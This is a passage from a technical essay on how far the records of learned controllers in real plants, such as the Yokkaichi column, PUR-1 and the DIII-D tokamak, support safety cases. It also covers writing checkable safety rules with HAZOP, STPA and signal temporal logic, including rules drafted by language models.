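Learned controllers have operated real equipment in a chemical plant, a gas plant, data centres, fusion experiments and a small nuclear reactor. Most of them set only a few valves, heating beams or rods, and could be overruled by simpler equipment or people. The companies and laboratories that ran them report savings and steady operation. How strongly those results support a case for safety depends on what each controller could move and what could overrule it.

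### Two valves on a distillation column

ENEOS Materials runs a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level while the plant recovers as much waste heat as it can to save steam. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, reports that conventional control had not managed both, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yokogawa had developed a reinforcement learning algorithm, FKDPP, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. In 2020, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials began a project to let the algorithm control the two valves.

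They built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller there. Engineers then reviewed its actions and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its behaviour or if the energy benefit was unclear. For six months, operators read its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The controller got direct access to the valves only after that, and within rule-based limits. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's alarms and interlocks (fixed rules that block or force an action under set conditions) stayed active, and operators could switch from the AI back to conventional control.

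The first run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of tests, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C. Steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. By 2026 the system had been in routine production for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

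More than one version of the controller ran during those four years. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after maintenance work had modified the plant. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new, more stable version took over in April 2022, just after a maintenance shutdown, and that plant staff were working on further refinements. Both accounts could be true if the plant changed again later. For an assessor, though, each new version starts a new record, because retrained networks that behave the same on familiar data can behave differently on other data.

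According to the same account, operators telephoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they might stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They could have stopped it themselves. The unfamiliar moves turned out to be harmless, and the operators now feel comfortable leaving the controller alone. That eases their workload, but it probably also makes them slower to intervene when an unfamiliar move is harmful.

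Yokogawa (2025) has since announced a larger installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated FKDPP agents directly control the removal of acid gases, chiefly carbon dioxide and the poisonous hydrogen sulphide. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing Yokogawa control system to use its safety functions. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports savings of 10–15% in steam and in amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases), and about 5% in power. A detailed evaluation was still under way in October 2025. It would need to cover the agents running together, since controllers that are each safe alone can still compete for the same cooling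 or steam.

### Data centres and a power grid

In 2016 Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, trained neural networks on data-centre sensor records to predict energy use, and operators applied the system's recommendations themselves. In 2018 Google let the system act directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of different combinations of settings, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety constraints. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence. The local control system then checked each instruction against the operators' own limits, and operators could leave AI control at any time. Google reported that energy savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months.

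In 2022 a DeepMind team described similar live trials with Trane, a maker of building equipment. Cooling energy fell by about 9% and 13% at the two commercial sites. Phaidra, a company founded by former DeepMind engineers, now sells this kind of control. Data centres are a relatively safe place to try it, because if the cooling falls short, servers slow down or switch off, which is expensive but rarely dangerous.

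Power grid operators have been more cautious. Ruisheng Diao and colleagues reported in 2020 that a reinforcement learning agent was running in a control centre of the State Grid company in Jiangsu, China. It exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes and suggested settings to keep voltages in range and reduce losses. The published tests calculated the effects of its suggestions on snapshots of the real grid, which makes them closer to the hotel controller's shadow trial than to the operation of the two valves at Yokkaichi.

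### An auxiliary rod in a research reactor

PUR-1, a teaching and research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, is licensed for about 12 kW. In July 2026 a reinforcement learning model adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho, some 2,100 km away. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes this as the first time a geographically distributed system had adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time.

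The team first closed the loop with an ordinary automatic controller, then handed the adjustments to the learned model, which ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics. The system linked computers in Idaho, a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia and the reactor itself. It smoothed out small power fluctuations and held the reactor steady without anyone on site moving a control rod by hand. Chris Ritter, a division director at the laboratory, said that the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment". Neither Idaho National Laboratory nor Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reports how long the run lasted or how far the power moved.

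*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, August 2026) describes the equipment but does not report the July run. A digital twin is a computer model that follows the real plant using live measurements. This one can move only an auxiliary rod, which consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container on an aluminium arm. It cannot move PUR-1's three control rods, which regulate the reactor's power by absorbing neutrons. The auxiliary rod belongs to a test rig in the reactor pool that has its own controller. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, which lets data through in one direction only, and the twin's commands go only to the rig. Someone who took over the computers in Idaho would therefore have no network route to the control rods.

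This arrangement lets an assessor put a limit on the harm without knowing anything about the network. In a steady reactor, each fission leads on average to exactly one more. Theos and colleagues calculate that about 0.75% of PUR-1's neutrons appear with a delay, from the decay of fission fragments. As long as a disturbance raises the average by much less than 0.75%, the power grows slowly enough for rods to respond. So if moving the auxiliary rod through its full travel changes the average by only a small fraction of 0.75%, no sequence of commands to that rod can make a steady reactor's power rise faster than the safety system can act. Theos and colleagues measured the rod's effect along its travel and describe it as small.

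The rest of their evidence is more mixed. Over two cycles from start-up to 65% power and back, the twin's predicted power differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average. A controller that trims fluctuations of a percent or so must therefore rely much more on live readings than on the twin's forecasts. A fast learned model of the neutron distribution differed by 3.6% from the simulations it was meant to reproduce, but by 17.8% from measurements made with gold foils in the reactor. Part of that gap is probably due to the foils' position at the edge of the core, where there are fewer neutrons and percentage errors are larger. Even so, anyone who checked the model only against the simulations would have underestimated its error against the foil measurements by a factor of about five.

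The system has to complete each cycle within one second, and encrypted long-distance transmission takes about 0.39 seconds of that. The twin's power estimates fit into the remaining time, but its three-dimensional display sometimes does not. When data packets go missing, an estimator uses a model to project the last known state forward until measurements return, so the controller works from a prediction during an outage. The auxiliary rod's position sensor also gave false readings when its ultrasound bounced off nearby objects. The team fixed this by moving the sensor and filtering its signal.

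A conventional optimiser can also drive the rod, and Theos and colleagues list its limits on power, reactivity (the rod's effect on the chain reaction) and the rate of power change. Chatzidakis (2026), who leads the Purdue group, presented a related design that restricts the available actions by rule, forecasts the result of each one, and rejects any that would break a safety constraint. It is unclear from Idaho National Laboratory's announcement whether the learned model in July had comparable limits. If it had none, the small rod and the reactor's safety system were the only protection, which may well be enough at 12 kW.

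Steady operation is also the easiest test for such a controller. Agarwal (2026), in *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)*, proposed harder tests for another Idaho project at PUR-1, including a drifting sensor, a noisy rod position, falsified data, a blocked connection and a sudden change in reactivity. As of March 2026, the project had moved the rod remotely, but these tests were still proposals.

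### Heating and shaping a fusion plasma

Learned controllers have far more authority in fusion experiments, for a few seconds at a time. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, reported in *Nature* that a neural network had set the voltages of all 19 control coils in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, 10,000 times a second. The network, trained by reinforcement learning entirely in a simulator, held the plasma in several shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once.

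Later work used DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, and addressed tearing modes, instabilities that break up the magnetic structure and can end the plasma abruptly. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Conlin and colleagues, 2024), a controller adjusted the plasma's shape and the power of its heating beams to keep the estimated chance of tearing below a threshold. *Active Tearing Mode Avoidance with Machine Learning Controllers* (Rothstein, Seo and colleagues) applied reinforcement learning to the operating conditions planned for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France.

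Researchers had built most such controllers as one-off demonstrations. PACMAN, a framework from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, combines many of them in one system. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) covered its journal publication in September 2026, but *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) had already described five of its tests in November 2025.

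One system used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to set the power of the particle beams and microwaves that heat the plasma, subject only to fixed machine limits. A second controlled only the beams, to suppress waves in the plasma. A third controlled the beams, microwaves and gas supply together, to reach a target density and rotation. A fourth only predicted bursts of energy from the plasma's edge and passed their probability to a separate control program.

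The tearing-mode experiment divided the work in a way that an assessor would find easier to follow. A learned model estimated the probability of a tearing mode, and a hand-written rule acted on the estimate. When the estimate passed 10%, the first microwave source turned towards the place where the instability would form. At 20% the second followed, and so on. People can read and dispute these thresholds, even if they cannot do the same with the network that produces the probability. The model gave about 200 milliseconds' warning, and a microwave mirror takes roughly 100 milliseconds to have an effect, which left little time to spare. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) has since reported warnings of more than 500 milliseconds.

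PACMAN runs its loop about every 20 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve each command, so the protection has to be automatic. The last stage keeps every command between a fixed minimum and maximum. Such limits would stop an extreme command but not Flat in the invented reactor, because its 0.5 K of cooling is within the permitted range however hot the tank gets.

If a sensor that a controller needs is faulty, that controller sends no command. gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, writes that PACMAN also resolves conflicts between controllers. In the design that Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues describe, it does this by sending neither command and telling the operators. Rothstein and colleagues admit that "sometimes inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action", and suggest that a later version could shut the plasma down in a planned way.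 Leaving the controls where they were let the batch reactor in Kletz's account overheat, and it can be dangerous in any process that needs continued action to stay safe.

A failed experiment on DIII-D usually wastes a few seconds of plasma, and the team can try again. Rothstein told gHale that the first model took months to install and the second a couple of days, and that the team could now retrain a model and install the new one the following week. That pace suits a research machine, but a chemical plant that changed its controller every week would never build up much of an operating record for any version.

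### Advice, and a plan

Much of the AI in nuclear plants does not control equipment. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in 2024 that its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use a language-model tool from the startup Atomic Canyon to search and summarise plant documents. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) mentions a toolkit from Microsoft and NVIDIA that drafts licensing documents and looks for gaps in them. PUR-1 has an assistant that answers questions about operating procedures and interlocks and displays the passages it relied on beside each answer. Such a tool can still contribute to an accident if an operator acts on a wrong answer, but the operator can check the passage first.

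Other advisory systems work closer to the controls. *The OAPS solution* (2026) describes a system for pressurised-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, which have to change their output as demand on the grid varies. It recommends how fast to add or dilute boron, which absorbs neutrons, in the cooling water, and the operators decide what to do. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) explains that the system's long-term predictions come from physical equations. An engineer can therefore check them in the ordinary way.

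At Yokkaichi, the learned controller was formally an adviser for six months, and operators typed in the settings they accepted. If operators accept nearly every setting, however, the plant behaves almost as it would under direct control. A record of how often operators refused a suggestion, and why, would show whether they were still checking.

China's Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System (ADANES), which the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented in Shanghai in July 2026, is still a plan. The chain reaction in this kind of reactor cannot sustain itself, so it dies away when the accelerator's beam stops, although the fuel still needs cooling. Zaremba, quoting *China Daily*, lists five layers of AI for ADANES: shared data, models of the physics, control of the physical system, coordination of software agents, and continuous evolution. The fifth would be the hardest to assure. If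 "evolution" means that controllers keep changing while the plant runs, the version in use might no longer be the one that was approved.

Agarwal reports a survey of reactor developers, suppliers and universities that drew 47 responses. Only 21% regarded AI as necessary for reactor autonomy.

### Authority, override and what the records leave open

| System | What it could move | What could overrule it | Time in operation |
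|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi chemical plant | Two valves on one column | Rule-based limits, interlocks, operators' off switch | Over four years, in at least two versions |
| Fadhili gas plant | Acid gas removal unit | Safety functions of the existing control system | Since 2025 |
| Google data centres | Cooling settings | Checks by the local control system, operators | Direct control from 2018 |
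| PUR-1 research reactor | One auxiliary rod | The reactor's separate safety system | One demonstration, length unpublished |
| TCV tokamak | Voltages of 19 coils | The machine's own protection | Plasmas lasting a few seconds |
| DIII-D tokamak with PACMAN | Beams, microwaves, gas supply | Fixed limits on every command | Plasmas lasting seconds |
| Jiangsu grid agent, OAPS | Nothing | Operators decide | Advice only |
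| ADANES | Nothing yet | Not settled | Plan |

No system in the table combines wide authority with years of operation in a plant where a mistake could kill people. The systems with the most authority ran for seconds on research machines, and the one with the longest detailed record moves two valves. These records are evidence only for systems and conditions similar to those they cover.

A clean record also reflects the performance of the whole installation. At Yokkaichi, rule-based limits could change the controller's commands before they reached the valves. The more often they did, the more the four good years are evidence about the limits rather than the controller. The production figures would not reveal how often this happened, and the published accounts do not include the number of changed commands, although a plant could easily log it.

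A long run also doesn't guarantee that the controller ever met the dangerous condition. Flat works well until the invented reactor's heating stays above 0.5 K per step. If that happens at random, once every five years on average, there is a 45% chance that four years will pass without it. Flat would then have a record as long and as clean as the one at Yokkaichi.

Finally, a run without a takeover doesn't test whether a takeover would work. The hand-written cooling rule from the first section keeps the invented reactor within its 365 K limit if the reactor starts below 362.5 K. Suppose an operator loses confidence in the learned controller at 364.5 K, with the cooling off and the reaction at full heat, and switches to that rule. The rule starts raising the cooling at once, but the valve can increase it by only 0.25 K per step, and the temperature peaks at 366 K. The operator was right to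 switch and the rule worked as designed, but the switch came too late to keep the reactor within its limit.

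## Writing down what must never happen

The valves at Yokkaichi and the heating beams on DIII-D operated within limits that engineers had written down beforehand. Such limits form a partial specification. To write one, engineers need to know which states the plant must avoid and which actions lead to those states, but not how the controller should run the plant.

### From accidents to unsafe actions

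Chemical engineers usually look for dangerous states with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that the British company ICI developed in the 1960s. A team goes through the plant drawings one vessel or pipe at a time, combining guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For each combination, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it. For "less flow" in the invented reactor's cooling line, they would identify deposits in the jacket and the second reactor on the same water main as possible causes.

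HAZOP looks for deviations from what the designers intended. That works for the cooling pipe, which has an intended flow, but nobody specified the intended cooling setting for each temperature, because training was supposed to find it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson of MIT, starts from the accidents. It treats them as failures of control, so it also covers cases like Kletz's batch reactor, where every component worked.

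*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps and adapts them to reinforcement learning. A team lists the losses it wants to prevent, then the hazards that lead to them, then the constraints that would keep the system out of those hazards. A hazard must be a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, and one that the system never needs to be in. "The tank is above 365 K" is a hazard. "The valve sticks" is a cause, and "a hot summer" is part of the environment. "The tank contains hot liquid" isn't a hazard either, because the reactor can't work without hot liquid.

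Next the team draws the control structure, showing who can move what and which measurements they act on. It then goes through each control action and asks how it could produce a hazard. STPA lists four standard ways this can happen, shown here for the action "raise the cooling".

| How the action goes wrong | Example in the reactor |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The reaction heats the tank by 0.7 K per step and the cooling stays at 0.5 K, as under Flat |
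| Given when it is dangerous | The tank is already cold and feed is still running, so unreacted feed builds up |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller waits until 364.5 K at full heating with the cooling off, and the temperature peaks at 366 K |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The controller stops raising the cooling once the temperature begins to fall, and the tank stays near its limit |

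The last step is to ask why each of these might happen. An engineer can trace an unsafe action by an ordinary controller to a piece of logic, but a trained network has no such pieces. So Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the task into phases and test the controller under disturbances in each one. Phases matter in a reactor too, since extra cooling is usually right while a hot batch reacts but can be wrong while operators are feeding a cold one.

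Senczyszyn and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery drone that must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. With one tree and no wind, the drone got past the tree in all 20 flights but broke the separation rule on the way, which the success rate alone would not have shown. The success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 m/s and 55% at 9 m/s. They conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, which seems generous given that it failed one flight in twenty at that speed. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee finding every route to a loss.

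A plant with a learned controller needs both methods, because HAZOP is better at finding how the plant can affect the controller, and STPA is better at finding how the controller can affect the plant. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work in a similar way. It uses a modified HAZOP for errors in what a system senses and infers, then a separate analysis for decisions that would be wrong even if the system sensed and inferred everything correctly. The HAZOP would cover a thermometer that reads 3 K low. The analysis of decisions would cover Flat, which reads the temperature correctly and still holds the cooling at 0.5 K.

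### Two rules for the reactor

To turn a constraint into something checkable, engineers have to name a measurement, a limit, a time and the assumptions they rely on.

The 365 K limit comes from working backwards from runaway at 380 K. With full heating and no cooling, the tank gains 1 K every ten seconds, so a trip at 370 K leaves 100 seconds to stop the reaction. The operating limit is another 5 K lower so that a modest overshoot doesn't shut the plant down. The richer feed in the first section, for example, took the tank to just under 367.75 K. This assumes that heating never exceeds 1 K per step and that the thermometer is accurate. With the derivation written down, an engineer who believes that stopping the reaction takes three minutes can object that 100 seconds is too short.

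A second rule comes from the last row of the table. A tank at 364.5 K is within its limit, but if heating and cooling are balanced at 0.25 K per step and the heating then jumps to its maximum, the temperature will peak at 366 K. So the tank should not stay near the limit for long. The hand-written rule from the first section starts raising the cooling at 362.5 K and, even at full heating, brings the temperature back to that level within 80 seconds. A reasonable requirement is therefore that after any reading above 362.5 K, the temperature returns to 362.5 K or less within 100 seconds.

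Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is a notation for rules of this kind. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, give its grammar. The basic statements compare a measurement with a number, and "not", "and" and "until" combine them. "A until[a,b] B" holds at step k if B holds at some step from k+a to k+b, and A holds at every step from k until then. Two abbreviations cover most needs. F[a,b] B ("eventually") means that B holds at least once in the interval, and G B ("always") means that B holds at every step. With ten-second steps, the two rules are

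G (T ≤ 365)

G (T > 362.5 → F[0,10] T ≤ 362.5)

STL also has a numerical version, usually called robustness, that measures how far a trajectory is from breaking a rule. For "T ≤ 365" at one step, the margin is 365 − T. "Always" takes the smallest margin over all steps, and "eventually" takes the largest in its interval. A negative result means the trajectory broke the rule.

Suppose a learned controller faces full heating from 361 K with the cooling off. It starts raising the cooling at 363 K, but raises it no further than 1.25 K per step. The readings, ten seconds apart, are 361, 362, 363, 363.75, 364.25, 364.5, 364.5 and 364.25. The temperature then falls by 0.25 K per step and reaches 362.5 K at 140 seconds.

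The highest reading is 364.5 K, so the margin for the limit is 0.5 K. For the timed rule, the worst interval starts at the first reading above 362.5 K, which is 363 K at 20 seconds. The temperature never falls below 363 K in the following 100 seconds, so the margin is 362.5 − 363 = −0.5 K. The controller stayed within the limit but broke the timed rule. If it had kept raising the cooling to 2 K, the tank would have been back at 362 K after 80 seconds.

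The timed rule also shows differences between controllers that the limit does not. Rising, which looked safe earlier, settles at 365 K under full heating. It satisfies the limit with no margin but breaks the timed rule by 2.5 K.

A margin in kelvin is easy to compare with measurement error. If the thermometer can be wrong by 0.5 K, a measured margin of 0.5 K means the true temperature may already be at the limit. Software can also compute the margin from old records, except for their last 100 seconds, where the timed rule may still be undecided.

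Both rules still allow a good deal that nobody wants:

| Behaviour that satisfies both rules | A rule that would forbid it |
|---|---|
| Feeding a cold tank, as in the batch explosion | No feed below a minimum temperature |
| Reaching 364.5 K with the cooling off and full heating, when it is too late to stay under 365 K | With the cooling off, at most 363.5 K |
| A thermometer stuck at 355 K while the tank heats up | Two separate thermometers must agree within 1 K |
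| Taking cooling water that the second reactor needs | A limit on what the two reactors draw together |
| Opening and closing the valve until it wears out | A limit on valve travel per hour |

The stuck thermometer is the most awkward entry because the rules are meant to apply to the tank, but software can only check them against readings. A record can therefore satisfy both rules while the tank overheats out of control.

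### From a plant limit to a requirement on a network

Developers of a learned component need to know how accurate it must be for the whole plant to stay within its limits. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an example from aviation. A camera on a taxiing aircraft films the ground ahead, a network looks for No Entry signs, and the system warns the pilots. Under the safety assessment, the system may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

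The network gets 12 images of each sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. Missing it therefore takes 7 or more misses. If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings it down to about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that misses one image in ten sounds poor, but here it is good enough. Pai also calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent samples to measure the error rate to within 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being further off.

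The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Twelve images of one sign in the same fog are nearly identical, and Pai notes that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input. Suppose a network misses 5% of images in clear weather, and every image in one taxi operation per thousand because of fog. Its average miss rate is 5.1%, well within the requirement. But it misses the sign in at least one operation per thousand, five times as often as the assessment allows.

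The reactor optimiser in the first section used a learned plant model that underestimated heating by 0.2 K per step, or 2 K over a ten-step plan. If that is the model's largest error, the optimiser must plan to stay under 363 K to keep the tank under 365 K. The requirement "never exceed 365 K" then becomes "never underestimate heating by more than 0.2 K in a step, and plan to stay under 363 K". Developers tend to report the average error, but an average of 0.2 K would not be enough, because the new requirement limits the largest error.

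A policy that sets the cooling directly makes no prediction, so engineers cannot limit its prediction error. They can still limit how often it needs the trip, for example to once in ten years. The policy makes about 32 million decisions in that time, so even 99.99% accuracy on test data would not show that it stays within that limit. The requirement has to apply to the policy and plant running together, and engineers would have to prove it for the two together.

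### Rules drafted by language models

Plants keep most of their safety knowledge in procedures, regulations and incident reports. Translating these into formulas takes someone who knows both the plant and the logic. Language models could plausibly do much of this translation.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies, mostly on specifying, checking and enforcing what language-model agents may do. Leading models wrote temporal-logic formulas with correct syntax more than 90% of the time, but the formulas often did not match the meaning of the source text. The survey's most precise figures come from a benchmark in a different formal language, used for planning problems. GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases and the correct meaning in 24.8%. The best model trained specially for the task got the meaning right in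 34.2%.

Those figures are for an old model and a different task, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very uncertain. Ye and colleagues' experiments are closer to plant work. Their benchmark pairs 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese with reference STL formulas. The requirements come from six fields, including industrial systems. In an automatic comparison, 26% of the formulas that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote from English requirements were marked correct. People who judged 100 of them, allowing for harmless differences in wording and form, accepted 53%. DeepSeek-V4 scored 50%, and a small model that Ye and colleagues trained to use tools for unit conversion and arithmetic also scored 53%. A plant could run that small model on its own computers without sending its procedures to an outside company. Newer models have since replaced the large ones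 in this test and may do better, but if only half of the drafted formulas are correct, they still need a thorough check.

The typical errors involve units, logical operators and choosing the wrong signal. Suppose a procedure requires more cooling "if the temperature rises above 362.5 K". The rule could apply whenever the temperature is above that level, or only at the moment it crosses it. Under the second reading, the rule would never apply to a tank that started at 363 K. Confusing units can be worse. If the thermometer reports degrees Celsius, the rule "T ≤ 365", written for kelvin, would hold throughout a runaway.

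Choosing the wrong signal is easy to overlook because many tests don't check for it. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) points out that translation systems score almost perfectly on existing benchmarks, but that these measure only the logic, not whether a system can connect the terms to the right things in a new setting. In the reactor, "the temperature" could mean the temperature of the tank or of the water leaving the jacket.

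A wrong formula is dangerous because all later work relies on it. A proof tool will happily confirm that a controller satisfies a rule that nobody intended. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, therefore propose treating each machine-written rule as a candidate. A language model proposes it, independent tools check it, and any failure goes back to the model for another attempt. People review the result, and each rule keeps a record of its source, its assumptions and the checks it has passed. For the reactor's timed rule, the checks would be roughly these:

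- **Syntax.** The formula parses.
- **Types.** Temperatures are in kelvin and intervals are in steps.
- **Satisfiability.** Some trajectory meets all the rules at once. A draft that required at least 366 K during feeding would contradict the 365 K limit.
- **Traceability.** The rule leads back to a sentence in a document and to a hazard.
- **Conformance.** Replaying old plant records gives sensible results. A rule that flags every ordinary Tuesday is probably wrong.

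These checks are sensible, but some mistakes would pass all of them. Suppose the model takes "within 100 seconds" to mean 100 steps and writes F[0,100]. The formula parses, its interval is in steps, and it contradicts nothing. It translates back to the right sentence, and because it is ten times too lenient, the old records are even less likely to violate it than the correct rule. An example that an engineer has already judged would expose the mistake. The sample trajectory above took 120 seconds to return to 362.5 K, which is too long, yet the faulty rule accepts it. The 2025 benchmark supplies sample trajectories for this purpose, and a plant team could write a dozen for each rule in an afternoon.

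Zheng and colleagues propose keeping all of a system's rules, assumptions and contracts in a "living assurance specification" that testers, verifiers and the plant's monitoring software all use. They present this as a research goal and report no experiment on how many faulty drafts the checks would catch.

Language models may be more useful earlier in the process. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can go wrong, similar to STPA's four, and reports, from one worked example, that language models are effective at working through it. Still, mistakes do less harm at that stage, because an engineer can cross out an irrelevant hazard in a minute, while a wrong formula may stay in use for years.

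### Can anyone finish the list?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that nobody can completely specify harm for an AI system, however good the data or the algorithm, because harm is defined outside the specification. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025) gives a short version of the mathematics. Let O be the truth about whether something is harmful, and S what the specification says about it. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the truth is beforehand, and the mutual information I(O;S) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's result is that for any ambiguous or context-dependent concept,

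I(O;S) < H(O)

so some uncertainty always remains.

Young's strict inequality, I(O;S) < H(O), depends on an assumption that is very close to its conclusion. Young derives it from a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, but that theorem only shows that I(O;S) cannot be larger than H(O). By definition, I(O;S) = H(O) − H(O|S), where H(O|S) is the uncertainty left once the specification is known, so the two are equal whenever the specification leaves no uncertainty about O. For example, if a tank bursts exactly when it passes 380 K, a rule about 380 K determines whether it will burst. To get a strict inequality, Young has to assume that no specification could settle what counts as harm.

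The assumption is reasonable for some kinds of harm. Young's example is medicine, where people have tried for millennia to define harm. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) makes an older version of this argument, about rewards. A contract that covered every possible state of the world would perfectly align an employee with an employer, but nobody can write one, and rewards are unavoidably incomplete in the same way. People still work under incomplete contracts because laws and customs fill many of the gaps, as trips, operators and inspectors do in a plant.

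Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful about defining harm. They suggest that an event caused harm if it led to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Engineers could then put a bound on harm in a specification and check it against a model. Kletz's accident fits this definition well, since more cooling would have prevented it. But someone has to choose the default and rank the outcomes, which is easy for an explosion and harder for a trade-off such as cheaper medicine at a slightly higher risk to the neighbours.

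Process engineers usually reply that a plant's hazards are few, physical and long studied. A tank can get too hot, too full or too highly pressurised, and people can recognise these dangers without a theory of harm. McDermid and colleagues make a similar distinction for transport. The driverless trains of London's Docklands Light Railway have a good safety record in a well-defined, partly controlled environment, while a driverless car faces open roads and goals that its designers can only partly define. A chemical plant is closer to the railway. Young's own remedy also fits this reply. He proposes physical bounds on a machine's speed, force and reach, much as a circuit breaker responds to current regardless of what the software does. People have to choose those bounds, and they know how to do so for a plant.

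"Long studied" is the weakest part of the reply. The plant in the batch explosion had already made hundreds of batches, and a formal hazard study preceded the accident Kletz described. In both cases people lacked knowledge of chemistry or software, but what counted as harm was clear. Experience also comes mainly from the conditions in which people have run the plant. A learned controller often saves money by running the plant differently, so it may enter conditions where people have the least experience. Young's argument therefore does not show that a plant's list of hazards must be incomplete, but past accidents give good reason to expect that it will be.

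### How a missing rule shows itself

A missing rule cannot set off an alarm, so it usually shows up when something goes wrong, or nearly does, while the plant is well within every existing rule. If a relief valve lifts, a trip operates or an operator takes over, the plant's software should record the margin of every rule at that moment. If all the margins were large, either the intervention was unnecessary or a rule is missing. The operators' worried telephone calls during the first run at Yokkaichi were also worth checking against the list of rules, even though the valve movements that prompted them proved harmless.

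Developers can also look for gaps in the written rules before start-up by training a controller in simulation with those rules as its only restrictions and showing the operators what it does. Suppose heating in the reactor is steady at 0.5 K per step and the reward favours high temperatures. A controller could satisfy both rules while letting the tank swing between 362.5 K and 364 K every 100 seconds. At one point in each cycle the tank is at 363.75 K with the cooling off, and a jump to full heating would then take it to 365.25 K however quickly the controller responded. An operator who saw that pattern would object at once, and the rule about temperature with the cooling off would forbid it. But the search can only find problems that the simulator models, and this simulator leaves out unreacted feed.

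Finding that gap takes a process chemist. Maintenance technicians know which valves wear out and which trips they bypass, and operators know which alarms they have learned to distrust. The developers know which behaviour earns a high reward, but they should not search alone, because they are likely to overlook the same things when writing the rules as they did when choosing the reward. In Kletz's case, someone who understood the reaction and someone who understood the program needed to review the instruction about faults together.

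The search also has to be repeated. In the United States, plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals must revalidate their hazard analysis at least every five years, but at Yokkaichi a new version of the controller took over less than two months after the first run ended.

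## Deciding how much authority the controller gets

A list of written rules will probably have gaps, so engineers also limit the harm the controller could do in a situation the rules don't cover. They decide what it may move and what other equipment is there to keep a wrong output from causing an accident. For the invented reactor they have four broad choices. The relief system in the table vents the tank into a closed vessel if the trip has not stopped the reaction.

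| Authority | What the learned system does | What stands between a wrong output and a runaway |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests a target temperature for the next hour | The operator, the conventional controller, the trip and the relief system |
| Bounded adjustment | Sets the cooling below 362.5 K, where a programmed rule takes over | The rule, the trip and the relief system |
| Full control beneath independent protection | Sets the cooling at every temperature | The trip and the relief system |
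| Part of the protection | Decides when to shut the reactor down | The relief system |

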